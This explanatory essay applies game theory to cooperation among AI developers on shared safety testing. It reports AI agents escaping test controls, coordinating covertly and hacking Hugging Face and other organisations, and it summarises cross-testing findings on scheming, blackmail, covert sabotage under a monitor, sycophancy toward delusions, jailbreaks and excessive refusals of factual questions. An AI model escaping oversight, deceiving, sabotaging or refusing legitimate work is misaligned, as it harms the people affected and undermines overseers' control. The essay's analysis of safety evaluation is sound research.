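# Sustaining cooperation among competing frontier AI developers on shared safety evaluation

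## Why rivals would test each other's AI models, and why they might stop

In shared safety evaluation, competing AI developers test each other's models, pool their test methods or results, or submit to a common tester. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and nothing obliges them to give competitors access to their models.

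Some developers have nevertheless tested each other's models since 2025, and in the second half of 2026 several announced plans to go further. An alarming event can lead rivals to start cooperating, but keeping it going is harder. Each member must continue to prefer cooperation, given what the others will do if that member stops. Cooperation that meets this condition is self-sustaining, and some simple game theory shows fairly precisely when the condition holds.

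A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities, for bad conduct such as deceiving its users, or for holes in the safeguards around it. In one common kind, which measures hacking skill, the tester gives the model software with a weakness and sees whether it can break in and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before customers get it. Testing just before release may no longer be early enough. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. At that stage a rival has no product to examine and depends on what the developer chooses to show.

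### What there is to share

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for laboratories to work together, including joint testing, pooled computing power and an agreed pause in development. Five things bear directly on evaluation, and each involves a different bargain between laboratories: access to models, test methods, results, incident reports and a common tester.

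Access is the most demanding form of cooperation. In cross-testing, two developers each run their own safety tests on the other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. The developer whose model is tested gets a check from people who did not build it. Felstead argues for the practice on the grounds that every laboratory has blind spots. But the developer also gives a competitor a list of its model's failures. If the tests require switching off some safeguards, the competitor gets an unusually clear view of what the model can do.

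Developers give up less by sharing test methods. A developer that shares its tests may see the rest of the industry adopt them, which is an advantage if formal standards follow. The main risk is that the answers become public, because the test would then measure very little. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a 2026 hacking evaluation, some AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) found the published paper and code behind the test they were taking and studied how the grading worked.

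*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI system for themselves. They therefore cannot pay more for the safer one. Comparable scores on a shared test would let them do so, which would benefit the developer with the best score. Publishing a poor score would help competitors market their models and give regulators something to ask about, so every developer has a reason to share results selectively.

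Incident reports have the most lopsided benefits of the five. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test prompted Anthropic to check its own logs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins it had missed, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. The disclosure thus gave a rival a large and immediate benefit. OpenAI's own gain was less clear, though it may have earned some credit for candour and a reason to expect similar reports from others.

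A report can also become evidence against the company that files it. In November 2026, Australia announced plans to make frontier developers notify it of incidents. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026), a law firm's commentary, noted that the announcement did not address limits on how companies' disclosures could be used. However, an official review released the same day recommended exploring protections for those who report. Companies respond to this sort of risk by choosing what to include in their reports. When OpenAI published its technical report on the July incident, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out what the company still had not disclosed.

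A developer that uses a common tester can get a verdict that outsiders might believe without showing its secrets to a competitor. But the tester then holds those secrets, its staff may have seen inside several rival companies, and the developer loses some control over the tester's conclusions. The AI Security Institute has played this role for three years with the companies' consent, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2026 that they would go further and bring in outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

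Most of the benefits of sharing that Felstead lists go to the whole group, such as faster learning from failures, less duplicated work, and a higher minimum level of safety across the industry, but the risk of exposure falls on the member that shares. This encourages free riding, in which a member reads everyone else's reports and uses their tests but withholds its own bad news. Free riding is one kind of defection, which also includes breaking an arrangement's terms outright.

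Cooperation also carries legal risk, because competition law forbids some agreements between rivals. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful safety work even when the fear has little basis. That fear now has some basis, since the Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit has accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

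### The shock of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI projects. The research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI, which called the episode a "warning shot", disclosed its part on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. It also urged other laboratories to search their own records. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government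 that one of its agents had got into official websites in June.

Joint plans soon followed. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American securities brokers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On 29 September the three companies, along with Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord that promises regular meetings on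 standards. In December several of the same firms helped draw up ten principles for human-centred AI, which do not set out to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

These agreements are easy to join but could become hard to keep, for example in a quiet year when reporting a test result honestly means giving a competitor a two-month head start.

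### The game, played once and played repeatedly

Suppose two developers have agreed to test each other's models honestly, share incident reports and delay a release if the tests find a serious problem. Each new generation of models is one round, in which each firm either cooperates by keeping the agreement or defects, for instance by withholding an incident report or releasing a model before the tests finish. The table gives one firm's payoff in each case, labelled with the letters game theorists use.

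| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A firm that cheats while its rival keeps the agreement earns T, the temptation payoff, because it benefits from the rival's openness and gets to market sooner. The rival earns S. Each firm earns R if both keep the agreement and P if neither does. The figures are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

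Suppose the two firms play the prisoner's dilemma once. If its rival cooperates, a firm earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its rival defects, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each firm therefore does better by defecting, whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 1 when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

Repeated play changes the incentives, because a firm that cheats today can lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. How much that loss matters to the firm depends on its discount factor, d, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A firm with d = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next round at 9 now. Suppose each firm cooperates until it discovers that the other has defected, then defects forever. A firm that starts cheating collects T in each of the k rounds before its rival finds out and retaliates. In the fastest case, k = 1, the rival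 retaliates in the next round.

A firm that always cooperates earns, in today's value,

R + dR + d^2 R + … = R / (1 − d).

A firm that starts cheating now earns T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which comes to

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P d^k / (1 − d).

Cooperation holds as long as honesty earns at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) leaves R ≥ T − d^k (T − P), and a little rearranging gives

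**d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The right-hand side is the extra payoff from cheating in one round, divided by the drop in the cheat's payoff once retaliation begins. With the figures in the table, it is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. Patient firms meet this condition easily. At d = 0.9 and a delay of three rounds, d^k is 0.729, and honesty yields a total payoff of 30, compared with about 20.8 for cheating.

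Suppose the firms are also in a race, and each round carries a 20% chance that one firm wins a lead so large that the game ends and neither needs the other's goodwill again. The next round is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times as much as this one. With the same three-round delay, d^k drops to 0.373, which is below the threshold, and cheating is worth more (about 12.5) than honesty (about 10.7).

| Rounds before detection (k) | d^k with d = 0.9 | d^k with d = 0.72 |
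|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.373 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.139 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.100 |

The agreement therefore survives a delay of six rounds without the race but only two with it. With a three-round delay, cooperation breaks down once the chance that somebody wins outright exceeds roughly 12% per round. The calculation also assumes that cheating has no effect on who wins. If cutting corners improves a firm's odds of taking the lead, which is the usual worry about an AI race, the temptation to cheat is greater than 5 and cooperation breaks down sooner.

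Nobody has measured k for AI developers, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that detection can be slow. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed forbidden messaging and internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a related problem in early July did not know of the message board or grasp what it meant. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, about eight weeks after the team first noticed it, even though OpenAI owned the computers and had every reason to look. The Australian government waited about three months to hear of the June breach. A competitor would presumably need longer to detect, from outside, something its rival wanted to hide.

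The chance of a decisive lead is more a matter of opinion. Askell and colleagues consider a finish line in AI speculative and think companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. If so, d stays high. They add in a footnote that very fast progress could make AI development resemble a game played once, even if no single company leaps ahead. This possibility carries more weight now than it did in 2019, because the AI Security Institute says that rapid progress in recent months has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

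Cooperation is possible when the inequality holds, but it is not guaranteed. If each firm expects the other to defect, both can keep defecting indefinitely, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

### When one firm's accident hurts them all

The payoffs so far leave out accidents. Suppose that whenever at least one of the two firms cuts corners, both should expect to lose 3 from the accident that may follow, through lost customers or rushed new laws. Three of the four payoffs fall by 3:

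| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 3 | −3 |
| Firm defects | 2 | −2 |

T is now below R, so a firm facing an honest rival does best to be honest too. A firm facing a careless rival still does best to be careless, since it faces the risk of an accident either way and would also lose the race by being cautious. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave and catch a hare alone. No firm here wants to cheat a partner who is keeping the deal, but each may doubt that its partner is keeping it.

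That doubt has a threshold. If p is a firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate, cooperating earns 3p − 3(1 − p) on average and defecting earns 2p − 2(1 − p), so the firm should cooperate when p is above one half. Raise the shared accident cost from 3 to 6 and p only has to exceed one fifth. In the original dilemma no amount of confidence was enough. (If two careless firms do a good deal more damage than one, caution becomes the better choice even against a careless rival, and the problem disappears. The stag hunt is the case in between.)

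Askell and colleagues point out in a note that repetition can have the same effect as a shared accident cost. In the earlier example, with d = 0.9 and detection taking three rounds, two firms that both follow the harsh rule earn 30 each over the whole game. If only one cheats, it earns 20.8 and the honest firm earns 7.3. If both cheat, they earn 10 each. This is again a stag hunt, and a firm should begin by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than about 23% likely to be honest. If detection takes one round, the threshold falls to 6%. Faster detection therefore makes cheating less attractive and lets firms that barely trust each other start cooperating.

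Whether AI developers are in a stag hunt depends on how much one developer's accident harms the others. Some of the harm clearly does spread, as chemical makers had found decades earlier. The Australian breach involved one OpenAI agent, but the government responded by planning a regulator with penalties for all frontier companies that want to operate in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Still, only OpenAI had to apologise, and the prime minister complained to its chief executive about slow disclosure. Piper Alderman notes that the plan has no draft legislation, no start date and no thresholds for who is covered, so it is unclear how much it would burden other companies. A developer that already meets the coming rules might welcome them. The evidence suggests that developers share some of the harm, but it doesn't show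 that the shared harm is large enough to bring T below R.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, drew up the most widely applicable list of what helps. Their concern was responsible development in general, meaning that a company invests enough in safety and will delay or drop a system that falls short. They describe two companies in a game like the one above and ask when cooperating has the higher expected value. In the letters used here, the condition is

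pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Each of the five factors moves one term. The last column applies them to shared evaluation.

| Factor | What changes | An example in shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises: the firm is more confident that others will cooperate | An outside check finds that a rival's past incident reports were complete |
| Shared upside | R rises | Joint tests catch faults that neither firm would have found alone |
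| Low exposure | S rises: cooperating alone costs less | Rules limit what a tester may do with what it learns |
| Low advantage | T falls | Large customers refuse models that skipped the tests |
| Shared downside | P falls | Developers come to see that a careless industry would face a harsh law |

Detection time is not on the list, but it works mainly through low advantage, because a cheat caught early collects T for fewer rounds.

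The factors also reinforce one another. When a company shows more trust in its rival, the rival has grounds to trust it in return, and after a betrayal each side's distrust feeds the other's. The factors can conflict, too. A full incident report raises trust because it is good evidence of honesty, but it also raises exposure because a competitor or a prosecutor would like to have it. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up in small steps, each waiting for the other's response before taking the next. Because little is at stake at each step, neither side can gain much by cheating.

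Companies can cooperate on how carefully to test and still compete on speed, price and quality everywhere else. Liability, regulation and customers who avoid unsafe products also give them incentives to make their products safe. Askell and colleagues credit these outside pressures with preventing a race to the bottom in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where being early is also very valuable. They judge the pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because so few people can tell how safe a system is.

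The argument assumes that being early brings a real advantage, which could be wrong. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle. If second place is nearly as good as first, the payoff for defecting while others cooperate (T) is hardly above the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), and there is not much of a dilemma. The dilemma is worst when the leaders are close together and first place is worth far more than second.

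### Where the game is too simple

The game assumes that a firm looking for defection eventually finds it and never raises a false alarm, but safety tests are less reliable. A badly built test can produce a poor score, and a model can score well by tailoring its answers to the grader. Agreements are also vague, so two honest companies can disagree about whether a result was "serious" enough to delay a release. Permanent retaliation works badly when firms make mistakes, because a single false alarm ends the agreement. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agreement has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty rounds, even if nobody cheats.

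Forgiveness is the obvious remedy, and Askell and colleagues recommend a degree of it, but punishment must still last long enough to deter cheating. At d = 0.9, with the original payoffs, two rounds of mutual defection are enough if cheating is detected immediately. If detection takes three rounds, the punishment has to last five, and both firms then lose five rounds of useful cooperation after every false alarm.

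Cooperation is also harder to sustain among more than two firms because the threat of retaliation is much weaker. Take six firms, the number that signed the White House accord, and suppose that each incident report lowers the reporting firm's payoff by 3 and raises every member's payoff, including its own, by 1. If all six report, each nets 6 − 3 = 3. If one keeps quiet while the other five report, it gets 5. Those are the same T and R as before, but the five that report still net 2 each. They would get nothing if the scheme folded, so they are better off tolerating the free rider than punishing it by leaving. The same is true with two free riders, when the remaining four net 1 each. With three, the rest only break even.

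A group can escape this problem if it can exclude the offender and carry on without it. That works only if reports circulate just among members, and Anthropic checked its logs because of the public version of OpenAI's disclosure. Publishing reports does the most good for safety but gives members the least reason to contribute.

The game also treats each company as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they often write as though firms cared only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Engineers who see themselves primarily as safety researchers may keep sharing even when the payoffs favor stopping, while sales staff may want to stop much earlier. A company can also defect without anyone deciding to. What one OpenAI team saw in late May did not reach the people who needed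 it in July. A promise in June to report such incidents promptly would have been of little use if the people making it did not know there was anything to report.

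## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and each published its results on 27 August. OpenAI described the exercise as the first major one of its kind between laboratories. In 2026 the two companies discussed a second, more formal round with their lawyers but apparently never signed an agreement.

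### The terms of the pilot

Each company chose its own tests and also ran them on its own models for comparison. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and of o3 and o4-mini, which worked through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers considered these four a fair sample of the OpenAI models that customers used most. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

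The companies ran all the tests through the API, the paid connection that lets outside software send queries to a model. They therefore tested the models themselves rather than products such as ChatGPT, which add instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the external filters on its models that would have interfered with the other's tests, but left the models' safety training in place.

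The companies exchanged results before publishing them. Bowman and colleagues say this was to avoid major misunderstandings about either company's models. Neither report mentions a right to veto or amend what the other side wrote. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, helped arrange the exercise and had earlier helped OpenAI design some of its tests.

The two companies did not have quite equal access. OpenAI could read and quote the reasoning that Claude wrote before answering, while Anthropic had to leave out every test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools worked poorly with the API version it required.

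The timing made publication less awkward. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports, so when the reports revealed GPT-4o's weaknesses, OpenAI could point to a successor that it said had improved on several of them. Anthropic had also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and reported progress.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI first tested whether Claude respected the instruction hierarchy, which puts the model maker's rules first, then those of the business that deploys the model, then the user's requests. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In another, users pressed the model over several messages to abandon its instructions, and Claude did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's testers had written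 those messages to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so Claude could be expected to have some advantage.

The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, were harder to interpret. The main test asked each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 different ways, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Claude did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader often missed polite or indirect refusals, and Claude tended to refuse that way. In a second test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. The models that did very well were o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off, and Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin.

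The companies' models differed most on factual questions. OpenAI tested how often the models would hallucinate, or state something false as fact, by asking them these questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Both declined about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% of those on music and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they answered a music question, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time.

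OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, which gave them more correct answers and many more wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 as for the two Claude models, so these models differed mainly in their willingness to guess. On this evidence, a customer would prefer Claude to o3 if avoiding errors mattered more to them than getting as many correct answers as possible.

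OpenAI's last group of tests measured scheming, a term it uses for lying, deliberately doing badly on a test and cheating to reach a goal. It ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated tasks that put the model's goals in conflict. In one task, the model could get a restricted tool only by promising not to use it. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed noticeably more. Every model's average scheming rate was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The two companies' models performed almost the same, even though OpenAI had built most of these tasks to catch scheming in its own smaller reasoning models.

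Another finding was harder to quantify but may have been more useful to Anthropic. When o3 was about to lie, its reasoning usually included an open statement that it would, while Opus 4's reasoning often contained plans for the same kind of deception without any word for it. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of dishonesty would therefore catch o3 more easily.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

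Anthropic automated most of its testing. A version of Claude played the user, invented the surrounding situation and talked to the model under test, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations. About 1,000 of them lasted 32 turns, and another 250 lasted 80 turns. Staff also read transcripts.

The most worrying results concerned misuse. When their instructions encouraged permissiveness, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks and recipes for drugs and bombs. In most cases, a simple request from the simulated user was enough. Opus 4 also gave some harmful help but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. The models also assisted with less dramatic wrongdoing. GPT-4.1 drew up a risky portfolio for a simulated 68-year-old widow who had said she worried about volatility, and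 calculated that the change would roughly triple the adviser's fees. Bowman and colleagues caution that filters they did not test might block much of this in practice.

In these extreme scenarios, the models rarely refused harmless requests. o3 did so about 4% of the time, and Sonnet 4 less than 1%. OpenAI's factual tests had suggested that Claude refused too much, while Anthropic's tests suggested that o3 did. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI asked factual questions and Anthropic mostly asked the models to do tasks.

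Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be losing touch with reality. It typically suggested professional help at first, then began to endorse the delusion after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Even o3 once accepted a cancer patient's increasingly implausible story that her oncologist was poisoning her, and gave her detailed advice on collecting evidence.

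Anthropic also used fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason and an opportunity to blackmail someone, which o3 did 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. The testers had to alter the scenarios for those two models, so the rates cannot be compared with those of other models. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that the behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how likely it is.

One test gave each model an ordinary task and a harmful one to complete secretly, while a second model monitored it for misconduct. Claude succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's models, which made Anthropic's own products look worse. Most of the difference probably came from the test setup, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps and so made them less capable.

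Overall, Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in either company's models and judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own.

### How far to trust the results

The pilot covered only models that were already on sale. That kept commercial secrets out of it, but any fault the tests found had already reached customers. Testing before release was possible at the time. According to NIST, the American standards agency, government institutes from the United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and gave the company their findings before the model's public release. OpenAI had therefore given two governments access to an unreleased model, but it did not give Anthropic such access in the pilot.

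Each company used its own tests. This introduced two opposite biases, and nobody measured which was larger. A company tends to build tests around the weaknesses of its own models, so a rival's model may pass only because its weaknesses are different. But the company's testing software also suits its own models, which puts the rival at a disadvantage. Anthropic's main testing software, for instance, handled tools through plain text instead of the method OpenAI recommends, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations.

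Rankings could also change from one test to the next. In Anthropic's main test, o3 resisted misuse better than Opus 4. Anthropic then had another automated investigator examine each model 50 times, mostly through short exchanges, and o3 showed no advantage over the Claude models. Both companies avoided precise comparisons for reasons like this, and OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

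The graders were also imperfect. Claude, an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, though usually without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI discovered how unreliable its automatic grader was only because people checked the transcripts.

Both companies published results that favoured the other, which is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI ranked Claude first at resisting conflicting instructions, and Anthropic praised o3. But two companies that hope to work together again have a reason to be polite in public, and an outsider cannot tell what either chose not to test or publish.

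### What the companies learned

The pilot offers only modest support for the idea that a rival will find problems the developer missed. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its internal tests had already found its reasoning models similarly strong. It singled out the range of situations as new, because Anthropic had tested for whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and the spiritual language that some models drift into during very long conversations. OpenAI found these tests useful for checking its models in unusual settings, but did not name a serious fault that its own staff had overlooked.

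Anthropic was similarly vague. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Claude and given them new evidence on robustness and instruction following, but they did not say which results had surprised them. OpenAI gave more specific advice, recommending that future work pay particular attention to Claude's high refusal rate on factual questions.

The clearest benefit in the published reports went to the company doing the testing, though the companies may have kept their most embarrassing discoveries to themselves. OpenAI found that its grader misread a style of refusal that was more common in Claude than in its own models. Anthropic found that its software put models it had not been built for at a disadvantage. A laboratory that tests only its own models could overlook such problems for years.

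Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic both hoped to continue the tests with more subjects and future models, and wanted other laboratories to do the same (TechBriefly, 2025). In its official report, OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but thought shared tools and standards would make another round easier. In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues complained that the tests took substantial logistical work and expected close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of the company's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers with less effort.

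### The dispute over access

On 1 August 2025, before the test results were published, news emerged that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to its API over a different use of Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using its service to build a competing product, according to WIRED's original report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

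The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI described this as standard industry practice and called Anthropic's decision disappointing.

Safety testing is hard to separate from commercial research. A company that asks a rival's model to write software can learn both whether the code is secure and how good its own next product needs to be. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which left the companies to decide which uses qualified.

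The joint publication went ahead 26 days after the news broke, so the dispute did not end the pilot. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it may seem, because the testing had finished in early July and neither company needed further access to the other's models to publish.

### The agreement that nearly happened

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. The most specific summary of the terms is *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, to test them for weaknesses and potential dangers. Both would have promised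 not to keep the other's data.

Journalists then disagreed about whether the talks were continuing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* both cited The Information in reporting that the companies were negotiating. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan took this from a summary of the reporting on the podcast The AI Daily Brief.

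The second version is more likely. The Information wrote that the companies "neared" a deal and placed the talks in the recent past, before that summer's security incidents. The Chinese summary's headline describes the talks as current, but its text places them earlier in the year. Rai and Mint may have made the same mistake as the headline. The talks probably ended before July 2026 without a signed deal. It is not publicly known who ended them, when or why, or whether the companies resumed them after the incidents. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement.

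Ehsan, writing for investors in Microsoft, suggested possible causes. A tester learns about its rival's capabilities and weaknesses. It might also use the rival's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. If a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it in writing, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit.

The first two explanations fit the reported terms poorly. The agreement covered models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sold, so a tester would have learned less than from an unreleased model. The promise not to keep data would have ruled out using the answers for training. The legal explanation is more plausible, since a company can be sued over a product already on the market. However, the companies had published failures in each other's models in 2025 without any publicly known lawsuit, and Ehsan offered no evidence that liability stopped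 them in 2026.

Relations between the companies were also poor that year. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the US Defense Department the same night that Anthropic's talks with the department collapsed. The Indian Express' *How talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell apart* described the chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, as bitter rivals. There is no public evidence that these tensions affected the testing agreement.

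In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a more demanding arrangement. Leading developers would review one another's models before release, and governments would intervene only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. At a conference in September, he proposed that developers give rivals early API access. The rivals would run their own tests and warn the public about any fault that the developer left unfixed. Musk thought the prospect of civil or criminal claims would make such warnings hard to ignore, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted three or four Chinese companies to take part. But he acknowledged that xAI's competitors had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las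 grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

| | Pilot of 2025 | Draft agreement of 2026 | Musk's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | On sale | On sale | Not yet released |
| Access | API, with some filters relaxed | API | Early API access |
| Data from the tests | No published rule | Neither side keeps the other's | Not specified |
| Bad results | Exchanged privately, then published together | Not reported | Public warning if the fault remains |
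| Outcome | Completed | Apparently lapsed | Not accepted by mid-September 2026 |

### Two rounds of the repeated game

In the repeated game's terms, the pilot kept the temptation to cheat low. Suppose that exploiting a partner who shares only released models earns 3.5 instead of 5, because most of what the tester sees is available to any customer. If mutual cooperation still earns 3 and mutual defection 1, the threshold for d^k falls from 0.5 to 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2. In the earlier race example, where d was 0.72, cooperation could then survive a four-round delay before detection instead of a two-round one.

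But tests limited to released models are also less valuable. Suppose each company gets 1.5 per round from joint testing, 1 without it, and 2 from cheating. The threshold goes back up to 0.5. Each company also gains only 0.5 per round from cooperating, before paying for the engineers and lawyers. If those cost more than 0.5 per round, a company should stop cooperating even if it trusts its partner completely.

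This is a guess, but it could explain why the second round failed without anyone having cheated, and it fits the pilot's modest discoveries and Anthropic's complaint about logistics. It also suggests that making an agreement safer for its members can make it too weak to be worth keeping. Musk's version would be more valuable but riskier for its members. Tests before release could prevent harm, but a rival with early access would also learn what was coming and when. Musk observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had models of very similar ability, so that either could lose ground by pausing. When competitors are that close, a few weeks' notice of a rival's release is a large advantage.

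Some kinds of cheating are much easier to detect than others. The companies exchanged results before publication, so each could see whether the other had written something unfair. A company that runs an API can also monitor how a customer uses it, and Anthropic evidently noticed what OpenAI was doing with Claude Code. It is far harder to know whether a rival has secretly kept the answers and trained a model on them. The rival can promise to delete the data, but the other company has no easy way to check. Strict deletion would also hurt safety work, since OpenAI found its grading errors by rereading saved conversations.

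Anthropic responded to the alleged breach in 2025 by withdrawing OpenAI's ordinary commercial access, but said that safety testing could continue. This was milder than the permanent retaliation in the simple model. Limiting the punishment to the matter in dispute is a sensible way to keep one quarrel from ending all cooperation, though Anthropic may have been concerned only with its product.

The pilot's biggest weakness as a repeated game was that nobody had scheduled the next round. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance of another round, its discount factor of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below the 0.5 threshold for the original payoffs, so cooperation fails even when detection is immediate. A binding agreement with set dates could have fixed this. It could also have let a court punish a breach when no further round was planned, provided the injured company discovered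 the breach.

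## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

A standing organisation can avoid the pilot's scheduling problem because its members don't need a new contract each time they want to exchange something. Several frontier developers have belonged since July 2023 to the Frontier Model Forum, which passes sensitive information between companies. In 2026 three of the Forum's founders began planning another organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write standards for companies and decide who is qualified to audit them.

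### What the Forum's members share

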